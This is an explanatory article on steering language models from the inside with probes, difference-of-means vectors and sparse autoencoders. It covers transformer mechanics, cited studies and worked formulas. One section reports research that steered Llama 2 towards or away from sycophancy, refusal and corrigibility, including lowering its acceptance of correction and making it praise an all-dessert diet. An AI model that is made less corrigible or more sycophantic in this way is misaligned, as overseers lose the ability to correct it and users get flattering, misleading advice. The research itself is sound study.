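# Steering language models with probes and sparse autoencoders, and the knowledge and access it requires

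## What does it mean to steer a language model from the inside?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. People usually change how it writes by rewording the prompt or by training the network further on new examples (fine-tuning). Steering changes the numbers the network computes on the way from prompt to answer, and leaves the prompt and the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares this computation to a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the land, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path partway along.

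By 2016, before modern chatbots, researchers working on image generators had found a direction in the models' internal numbers that corresponded to smiles. For text, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can require as little as a pair of words. The researchers ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other, and added the difference back while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The addition changed the model's continuation from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This one pair of completions is only an illustration of what "steering" means.

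### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose the prompt is "In my opinion, the movie was". The software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table called the embedding. Each list has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, and as many as tens of thousands in large models.

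From there the lists pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the account of this process that most work on steering relies on. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token to another, so that the list above "was" comes to hold something about the movie and about the fact that an opinion is coming. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. Both parts read the token's current list, compute something from it, and add the result back in. If h₀ is the embedding of a token, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer k add, then after layer n the token's list is

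h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, so a seven-token prompt in a 40-layer model produces 280 residual-stream activations before the model generates any text. After the last layer, another table, the unembedding, converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. After each run of the model, called a forward pass, the software picks a token, perhaps "so" or "excellent", appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

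The layers of a language model communicate by adding to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Someone with access to the running model can therefore steer it by adding a vector of their own. If they add it at layer 20, for example, every later layer receives it, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens. Some parts of the network seem to clear out old information, so the vector may not survive intact to the end.

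### Features, and why researchers look for directions

A feature is a property of the input or the coming output that the model's activations represent, such as the text being in French, the tone being formal, or the speaker being sarcastic. The feature value is how strongly that property is present for a given input or token.

Researchers largely gave up looking for features in single neurons, the units inside an MLP, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The best-known case, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for several features. That explanation is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the classic evidence came from ordinary faults of early architectures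 and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The dispute matters less for steering than one might expect, because an active neuron also adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Both sides therefore work with directions, but they disagree about which directions are the natural units.

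An activation of 1,600 numbers is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space, and "direction" here means a direction in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the point as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once. If "formal" is one of them, the activations for formal sentences should lie far along it and those for casual sentences should not. The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis.

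*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a direction. In some models, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle, which keeps Sunday next to Monday in a way that a straight line could not. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim only makes sense for a particular model, layer, feature and set of data. Their best example is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers first trained linear classifiers to tell black pieces from white ones using the network's activations, and these were 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead had to tell whether a piece belonged to the player to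 move or to the opponent, which showed that the activations did hold the information in linear form.

Ostermann and colleagues argue that an approximate or local direction may be enough for steering, as long as it works well enough where one intervenes. In practice, one usually intervenes in the middle layers, where both reading and steering tend to work best. It is still an open question why the middle layers work better than the final ones.

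### Reading a feature and writing one

To read a feature is to compute its value from an activation. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. In the simplest case it multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight and adds up the results, which mathematicians write w·h. If p is the probability that the output will be in French, to borrow a case from *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the probe takes the form

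log(p / (1 − p)) = w·h + b,

with b a constant. The further the activation lies along w, the more confident the probe is of French.

To write a feature is to change the activation so that the feature becomes stronger or weaker. The simplest way is to add a steering vector v, multiplied by a number α, the steering strength:

h′ = h + αv.

The later layers then compute with h′ in place of h.

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, did both with formal and informal tone. They gathered sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian in which the same word appears once in its literal sense and once as slang ("sick" as ill, "sick" as excellent), so that the word alone could not reveal whether it was slang. They examined Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that finds many candidate directions without needing labels. One direction at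 layer 20 was active on only 24% of the slang tokens, but 97% of the tokens it was active on were slang, compared with about 41% of the whole sample. This reading of the model was rather patchy, since no single direction captured informality.

To steer the model's writing, Kialy and colleagues averaged the ten layer-20 directions that ranked among the hundred most slang-related in all three languages. They added the resulting vector at every token the model generated, with strengths from −150 (formal) to +100 (informal). Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" at the formal end and "LIT last night!" at the informal end. Average formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.548 at the formal end to 0.245 at the informal end in six other languages that were not used to find the directions. Another language model gave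 these scores, which correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62). The text began to break down at strengths above 100.

Adding a fixed amount is one kind of writing. Setting the feature to a chosen value is another, and the difference matters a good deal later on. If v has length 1, the present value of the feature is v·h, and to bring it to a target q one computes

h′ = h + (q − v·h)v.

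*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) uses a slightly more general form of this formula. Suppose one prompt has a formality value of −2 and another has 3. Adding 4 to each gives 2 and 7. Setting both to 4 means adding 6 to the first and 1 to the second, and calculating those amounts requires knowing the starting values.

Being able to detect a feature and steer with it doesn't show whether the model itself relies on that feature. Che and Li examined a direction in a small Gemma model that is active when a question concerns a person or film the model does not know. Pushing hard along this direction made the model decline to answer, but only when the feature's value went beyond the range that occurs on ordinary inputs. Within that range, the model's behaviour barely changed. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model, but it means that a strong steering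 effect is poor evidence about how the model normally reaches its answer.

### When the requirements arise

Steering can call for knowledge or access at three different times, and arguments about what it "needs" often run them together.

Developers can prepare a model for steering when they train it, though they usually don't. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which each concept contributes a separate term to every output score, so editing that term strengthens or weakens the concept. This removes the need to search for a direction after training, but developers have to build and train the model this way from the start.

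More often, the direction is found after the model has been trained but before any user's prompt arrives. The most common method takes the average activation over one set of prompts and subtracts the average over a contrasting set. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that this method needs labelled data and an exhaustive search for the best layer. Turner and colleagues used only two prompts. In a companion piece on applications, Shone and Dunlap use the output vectors of the model's neurons, which need no labels or further training, though someone or something must still pick the right neurons. All these methods involve looking at activations, and the direction they yield is specific to the model it came from.

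If steering requires something at inference, when the model answers, that requirement recurs with every new prompt. A team can label five hundred sentences as formal or casual once, in an afternoon, but it can't label each message a customer is about to send.

Instance-level knowledge is knowledge of a feature's value for each input. It covers both the present value (how formal the model's activation is on this message) and the desired value (how formal the reply should be). A letter to a judge should be more formal than a note to a flatmate, even if the activations start at the same value for both. Knowing that formal sentences score 3 on average is knowledge about a group of inputs, and doesn't determine the present or desired value for a particular message.

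### Levels of access

The terms used here for levels of access come from software testing, by way of the debate over how outsiders should audit AI systems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights and activations, and allows fine-tuning. Steering from the inside depends on being able to change the activations or weights as well as look at them. Outsiders can do this without holding a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which they run whatever procedures they like on a system through an interface, without being able to copy its parameters.

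The term "grey-box" has several meanings. Casper and colleagues apply it to any limited view of a model's inner workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, including both internal activations and output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the logs, system prompts and tool records that a company holds when it deploys another firm's model. The useful definition for steering is the narrow one in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), in which the user gets the text and the probabilities that the model assigned to it. Even these probabilities can be sensitive for a provider, because Charnock and colleagues warn that they can reveal details of a model's architecture.

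### The claim

A common view is that steering a feature requires knowing its value for each input and having white-box access to the model while it answers. The formula for setting a feature makes this seem plausible. The direction v can be prepared in advance, but the current value v·h exists only once the model has started on the prompt, the target q may differ between prompts, and the corrected activation has to go back into the residual stream before the next layer runs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) also classes activation steering as white-box control, separate from black-box prompting.

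Steering may require knowing a feature's value and having access to the model's activations, and either requirement could hold without the other. The first holds only if every way of writing a feature depends on its value for the input at hand. The second depends partly on how "steering" is defined. If it means editing activations during a forward pass, it requires access during that pass almost by definition. It is a factual question whether someone without that access could bring about the same change in the feature through the prompt, the output probabilities, the training data or the weights.

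## How does steering with a probe or a difference of averages work?

To steer a model with labelled examples, researchers first collect texts that have a feature and texts that lack it. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and compute a direction from the recordings. They then choose a layer and a strength, and add the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes.

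*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) is a good example to follow through all five. The researchers tried to strengthen or weaken seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and corrigibility (accepting correction from developers).

### From examples to a vector

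The examples were multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. Panickssery and colleagues ran each question through the model twice, once ending with the letter of the corrigible answer and once with the letter of the other answer, and recorded the residual-stream activation at that letter each time. The two texts differ in a single token, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the question contributed. The letter also affects the result, because activations for "A" always separated from activations for "B", whatever the behaviour. If "A" were always the corrigible answer, the vector would partly represent the letter "A".

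The steering vector is the average of these differences. When the examples don't come in pairs, one takes the difference of two averages instead:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation over the examples that have the feature, and μ₋ is the average over those that lack it. For paired examples, the two calculations give the same vector.

A logistic probe gets its direction from the same recordings by training. It converts an activation h into a probability p that the feature is present:

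p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

This is the log-odds formula given earlier, solved for p. Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and gradually adjusts them so that p moves towards 1 on examples labelled formal and towards 0 on those labelled casual. The finished w has one entry for each number in the activation, so it is also a direction and can be added to an activation in place of v.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that formal sentences averaged (3, 1) and casual ones (1, 1). The difference of averages is v = (2, 0). If a new message has the activation h = (1.5, 2), steering at strength 1 gives

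h′ = h + αv = (1.5, 2) + 1 × (2, 0) = (3.5, 2).

At strength 0.5 the result would be (2.5, 2), and at −1 it would be (−0.5, 2), more casual than before. The second number never changes because it is the same in both averages. At strength 1, a message that started at (3, 2) would end at (5, 2), well beyond the average formal sentence.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

No formula gives the right layer, so researchers usually try them all. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at every layer and measured the effect on 50 questions they had not used to build the vector. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Activations for opposite behaviours began to separate about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in the smaller model, the separation appeared quite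 suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

They then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In the larger model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the corrigibility vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. The sycophancy vector barely changed this model's score on the multiple-choice test, which was 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added. Adding the vector therefore made the model very slightly less sycophantic. The sycophancy vector did change the smaller model's free-text answers. When told that people should eat only dessert, the smaller model called this a great idea at strength 2 and warned about sugar at strength −2.

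Larger multipliers made the writing worse, as they usually do. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes a typical S-shaped curve in which the probability of words belonging to the target concept changes slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as the strength increases. The probabilities of other concepts change less regularly, although an earlier theory predicted that they would stay constant.

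Past a certain strength, steering can have the reverse of its intended effect. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), researchers steered two reasoning models towards mathematical concepts, then measured how strongly each concept registered when the unsteered model reread the text. At a strength of 0.3, the vectors moved 48 of 53 concepts in the intended direction in the 32-billion-parameter model and 36 of 53 in the 7-billion one. At 1.3, the text could collapse into connectives such as "So" and "Therefore", which made up 94% of the words. In a test on pairs of related concepts, adding a concept's vector at a strength of 2 left that concept weaker than it was without steering. The strength is therefore worth testing on sample prompts for each vector and model, because a setting that works for one may not work for another.

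### How the method developed

An early version of the idea had no fixed vector. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a small classifier to GPT-2. It could be a list of words on a topic or a single trained layer that detected positive sentiment. Before each new token, they calculated the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's stored activations would most increase the classifier's probability for the attribute a. They then took a step that way:

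ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

H stands for the keys and values, the intermediate results that attention keeps from earlier tokens, and ΔH is the accumulated change to them. The constant γ controls how much the size of the gradient affects the size of the step. Dathathri and colleagues repeated the step three to ten times per token. Without further constraints, this soon produces odd text that the classifier still scores highly. They therefore added a penalty for drifting from the unsteered model's predictions, and blended the steered and unsteered probabilities before choosing each token. The method adapts to every input but requires several extra passes through the network for each token.

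Inference-Time Intervention replaced the repeated calculation with directions prepared in advance. The attention part of each layer consists of separate heads, each of which moves its own information between tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the output x of only the 48 most accurate heads:

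x′ = x + ασθ

In this formula, θ is the direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, so α is measured in standard deviations. Li and colleagues used the probes mainly to choose the heads. For θ, they preferred the difference between the average true and the average false activation. Steering more strongly made the answers more truthful but less useful, since the model increasingly replied "I have no comment".

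Activation Addition, the method behind the "Love" and "Hate" example, needed no training. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL at the best layer by contrasting the word "weddings" with a blank, over 90% of its completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. The gains on other topics were smaller, mostly 5–20%, and there was no such gain for "art".

A vector computed from one pair of prompts also captures any other differences between them. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise, and extended the method to chat models and to behaviours more complicated than a topic. Computing a vector took them less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

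### Why a good probe can be a poor direction to push

Li and colleagues found that steering LLaMA-7B along a probe's weights, the direction that best predicts a feature, improved its answers much less than steering along the difference of averages. On a score that rewards answers for being both true and informative, the model got 30.5 without steering, 31.2 with a random direction, 34.8 with the probe's weights, and 42.3 with the difference of averages.

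The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the second number rises with sentence length and has nothing to do with formality, but longer sentences also raise the first number. Within each class, the two numbers then rise and fall together, say with a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 each. A probe can use the second number to estimate how much of the first is due to length, and subtract that part. If the activations are normally distributed, the probe's best direction is proportional to (5, −4) and classifies about 95% of sentences correctly, compared with 84% when measuring along v = (2, 0).

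But steering with the probe's direction, (5, −4), also changes the length. Moving h = (1.5, 2) along it until the first number has risen by 2 gives (3.5, 0.4), whereas adding v gave (3.5, 2). The −4 that made the probe accurate also lowers the second number from 2 to 0.4.

The general formula for the tilted direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies inside a class and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse discounts the directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that a logistic probe ends up with this direction, given unlimited data and the same spread in both classes. The plain difference of averages leaves the correction out. In one precise sense it is also provably the optimal fixed shift.

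The same paper tested both directions on factual statements. The researchers found the directions using sentences about which country a city is in, and added each to the activations for false translations such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". On their scale, 0 means the model's verdict did not change and 1 means it accepted the false statement as confidently as a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, the probe's direction scored 0.13 and the difference of averages 0.77, although the two were about equally good at classifying the statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 for the probe and 0.58 for the difference of averages. In that model, the probe's direction was better at making true statements look false, scoring 0.99 against 0.89.

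A direction that detects truth poorly can also steer a model well. The researchers computed one direction from probable and improbable text, regardless of whether the text was true. It detected truth worse than chance on some of the datasets, but it scored 0.70 when they used it to make the 13-billion-parameter model treat false translations as true.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the difference of averages disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe's direction did, by 0.27 against 0.06 on a standard measure of drift. Its advantage in steering might simply come from this larger disturbance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests this by holding the side effect fixed while trying a range of directions between the difference of averages and the best probe. The direction that reads a concept best was still not the one that steers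 it best. Sometimes a direction in between steered better than the difference of averages, depending on the concept, the layer and the texts. The difference of averages is therefore a sensible default, and trying a few directions between it and the probe takes little extra work.

A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether steering will work at all. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of tool-using agents in which a probe scored 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, yet the model failed to act on the information. A better predictor, according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), is how closely a concept at a given layer already aligns with the unembedding, which scores each possible next word. Over 24 concept families in each of five models, this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect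 that steering achieved. This makes sense because the added vector travels along the residual stream to the unembedding, and if it points towards the right words there, their probability rises. However, the test used simple binary concepts, and "be more corrigible" doesn't correspond to a particular set of words.

### Which activations to average

Until recently, researchers paid less attention to the choice of examples than to the formulas. Many recipes average the activations from texts that display the behaviour. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such texts are a good source. The study varied the texts and tokens from which it took the activations, but kept the same method of adding the vector and the same search over layers and strengths. The tasks were to make three open models mention a given thing, adopt a style, refuse, or write readable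 nonsense. An attempt succeeded only if another model judged that the behaviour was present and the text was still normal.

| Text run through the model | Final token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and an answer that shows it | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Ye and colleagues argue that a steering vector should capture the model's preparation to produce a behaviour, so it is best computed from activations taken before the text contains any example of that behaviour. At the last token of a prompt that asks for emojis, for example, the model is about to write them. An activation taken after the emojis have appeared partly records what the text already contains. The researchers tested this with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors taken just before the answer "small" made models produce opposites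 far more reliably than vectors taken from text that already included the answer.

The activation before an answer also contains much about the question and the chat format. To remove this, the researchers ran the same final question and opening words without the instruction or examples that called for the behaviour, and subtracted the resulting activation. With averaged vectors in Gemma-2-9B-IT, this raised the success rate from 60.1% with ordinary contrasting examples to 86.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 34.8% to 54.6%. All these figures are the best results across many layers and strengths, so someone who has to choose the settings beforehand should expect lower rates. Panickssery and colleagues also took activations from the final token of a prompt with its answer, the source that scored 24.8%, but their answers were single letters, so the table is only indirect evidence about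 their vectors.

Examples can also capture a different feature from the one they are labeled with. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of extracting a vector for risk-taking in four open models. They applied the same vector at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire about its attitude to risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behavior on the task. A vector built from questionnaire answers may therefore change what a model reports about itself without much changing its behavior.

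Even a vector that works on average fails on many individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven moved the model in the intended direction overall, and no type was clearly the best. But the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended.

### One vector, four tasks

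All these methods assume that a direction has a stable meaning. Adding more of a vector should give more of its feature, and adding two vectors should give both features. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, calls these two parts of the linear representation hypothesis "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition". Hewitt (2026) constructed a counterexample to each in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

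Hewitt found the vectors in these experiments by gradient descent, not by taking differences of averages. Each vector was adjusted bit by bit until adding it made a language model produce the desired kind of answer, with a penalty for disturbing the model's predictions too much. In the first experiment, a single direction steered for four different tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Which task the model performed depended only on how large a multiple of the direction was added. If the direction had meant "negative", a larger multiple should have produced more negative text, but it produced a different behaviour. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered well for a task of their own, and their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

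This refutes the idea that any direction that steers a model must have one meaning at every strength, and the idea that vectors which work separately can always be combined. It doesn't refute the weaker view that some directions behave linearly over some range, and Hewitt accepts that a surprising amount of linear structure exists and that additive steering works well. The experiments also don't show how common the counterexamples are, because Hewitt searched for them with an optimiser, which nobody does when averaging formal and casual sentences. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are strange objects too, and that anyone who considers them more natural should define "natural". That is a fair demand, but showing that a vector can exist doesn't show that it is likely to turn up in ordinary use.

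There is plenty of evidence that ordinary vectors work roughly as intended at moderate strengths. Steering moved 48 of 53 concepts in the right direction, and the response curves were smooth and S-shaped. The measure that predicts where steering succeeds also assumes that the model's output is approximately linear in the added vector, and its correlation of 0.86 or more would be unlikely if that approximation were very poor. However, the reversal at high strength shows that "intensity as scaling" can fail even for ordinary vectors. Someone who only wants to control a model should therefore test each vector at the strength at which it will be used, and test vectors together if they will be used together.

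Another kind of test supports Che and Li's caution about using successful steering to infer how a model works inside. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla built steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, using four methods at five layers, and then broke each vector down into the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from the same model. If the vectors encoded the concepts, the autoencoder's directions for those concepts should have been among the twenty largest components, but they were in at most 0.4% of cases. Poor directions or labels in the autoencoder could produce the same mismatch, so the result doesn't establish whether the steering vectors or the autoencoder missed the concepts.

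## How does steering with a sparse autoencoder work?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each of a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. One round of training gives tens of thousands of directions without labels, whereas probes and differences of averages give one direction at a time and need separate examples for each. To steer, researchers pick one of the SAE's directions and either add it to the activation or set its coefficient in that sum to a chosen number. They still have to do some labelling to find out which feature each direction corresponds to.

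### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder converts an activation h into a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The decoder converts that list back into an approximate copy of the activation, written ĥ:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b_dec

W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned constants, and σ is a rule that sets most values to zero. Each d is one learned direction, and its z is the amount of that direction in the copy. The list is much longer than the activation, and might have about 65,000 entries for a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers.

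Training adjusts the weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give the usual form:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its copy, so it penalises poor reconstruction. The sum of the feature values, ‖z‖₁, penalises heavy use of features, and β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

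Suppose that an activation is (2.4, 3.2) and that the SAE has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly as 2.4 × (1, 0) + 3.2 × (0, 1), with a sparsity penalty of 5.6β. It could also rebuild it exactly as 4 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of only 4β, so training favours the single direction. Researchers hope that directions which let the SAE rebuild many activations using only a few at a time also represent something meaningful in the language model. The loss doesn't measure whether they do, so researchers have to check this afterwards.

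The main variants differ in the rule σ. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU also sets positive values to zero if they fall below a learned threshold, and leaves larger ones unchanged. TopK keeps only the k largest values, which fixes the number of active features, so the sparsity penalty is unnecessary.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a current example, is a collection of SAEs for seven of the open Qwen models. The team used TopK with k set to 50 or 100 and trained a separate SAE for every layer, each with about 32,000 to 128,000 directions. It added a small extra term to the loss to prevent "dead" directions, which are never active on any input. It also discarded extremely large activations, which occurred mostly at the first token of a text and made training unstable.

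### Adding a feature or clamping it

The simplest way to steer with an SAE feature is to add its decoder direction:

h′ = h + αd

This is the usual steering formula, with d in place of a difference of averages, and it doesn't need the encoder.

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value, whatever its present value is. In the following formulas, α is that target value. The SAE's copy of the activation is imperfect, so the activation equals the copy plus a reconstruction error e. If r is everything in the copy apart from the chosen feature, then

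h = z(h)d + r + e,

where z(h) is the feature's present value. Clamping replaces z(h) with α and keeps the other terms, including the error:

h′ = αd + r + e

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes r and e, which leaves

h′ = h + (α − z(h))d.

Clamping a feature to 10 adds 8d if its current value is 2, adds 10d if it is inactive, and subtracts 2d if it is already at 12. In the last case, an intervention meant to strengthen the feature weakens it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition over clamping to avoid these sign changes.

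The formula resembles the one for setting a feature along a probe's direction, but here the encoder computes the feature's current value, and its weights for that feature, w, usually differ from the decoder direction d. Running the encoder again on h′ may therefore not give exactly the target value of 10. If w·d is 0.9, adding 8d raises the value by 7.2, from 2 to 9.2.

Some researchers leave out the error term, which is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) change one entry in the list of feature values, decode the list, and replace the language model's activation with the result. Because the error term is missing, this changes the activation even when the feature's value stays the same. They also scale the amount they add by the value of the most active feature on that input, so the size of the change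 depends on the prompt even though the method isn't a clamp.

In the best-known demonstration of SAE steering, from 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held this feature far above its usual value, the model described itself as the bridge. The blog post *i am the golden gate bridge*, which summarizes the research, reports that such features were active on the same subject in different languages and in images, and that the features closest to the bridge's concerned San Francisco and California. However, one striking feature out of millions is poor evidence about how an ordinary feature behaves.

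### Finding and labelling a feature

To find a feature for a given behaviour, researchers can run the same kind of contrasting texts as before through the model and the encoder, then rank the features by the difference in their average values between the two sets. This again requires labelled examples, but only to choose among directions the SAE has already learned.

In automatic interpretation, software gathers the passages on which a feature is most active, and a stronger language model writes a short description of what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people search about 50 million directions by the meaning of their descriptions and steer with the ones they find.

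*Qwen-Scope* gives two examples of how a developer might use this. In the first, a Qwen3 model was mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty answer, found a highly active one associated with Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered only in English. In the second, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style. Each is a single example, so they don't show how often the procedure works.

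Supervised selection relies more heavily on labelled examples. It scores every feature statistically and steers with a hundred or more of the top scorers at once. The score may be the difference in the feature's average value, the difference in how often it is active, or the mutual information between the feature and the behaviour, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Liu and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring features are the best to steer with. In Gemma-2-2B, success at changing sentiment, reducing toxicity and resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory generally rose quickly as they added features, then levelled off or fell. They also built 32 alternative sets, each combining the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Some of these sets beat the actual top 100. By itself, this is weak evidence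 that the highest-scoring features aren't the best, since the best of 32 draws will often beat a fixed choice by luck.

Their explanation is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features. Formality, for example, might be split into features for legal prose, official letters and polite requests. Some of these may score poorly on the researchers' examples and still steer well. Liu and colleagues therefore added features with directions close to those of the top scorers, giving less weight to the more distant ones. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the success rate for reducing toxicity from 80.8% to 85.3% with one scoring method. The gains were modest across all the methods, models and tasks, ranging from almost nothing to 4.5 percentage points.

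### Input features and output features

Automatic descriptions and statistical scores depend on when a feature is active, but steering depends on what the feature does to the model's output, which can be quite different. Arad and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2 that is strongly active on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary. Strengthening it further produced "school school school", as if the model were continuing from the word "primary". A feature in a later layer promoted the word "hair", and at a suitable strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

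They call the "primary" feature an input feature and the "hair" feature an output feature. To tell the two kinds apart, they first find the words associated with each feature. They apply the model's usual final rescaling to the feature's decoder direction, multiply the result by the unembedding, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. This technique is called the logit lens.

The input score measures how well the 20 tokens from the logit lens match the text on which the feature is active. For each feature, Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences that activated it strongly, and picked the token in each sentence where the feature's value was highest. The score is the fraction of these picked tokens that are also among the 20 from the logit lens. The "primary" feature scored 0.82, and the "hair" feature scored 0.

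The output score comes from a small steering experiment. The researchers gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and steered strongly with the feature. They then found whichever of the feature's 20 tokens now ranked highest among the possible next words, and computed

P = (1 − r / |V|) × p,

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Since P is close to zero on a neutral prompt without steering, one run of the model per feature is enough. The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005.

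The researchers computed both scores for 100 random features in each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that tend to follow the word the feature is about, such as "lenses" for a feature about "contact". Steering with averages tends to work best in the middle layers, so a low output score there may only mean that a feature acts through later features and has little immediate effect on the next word.

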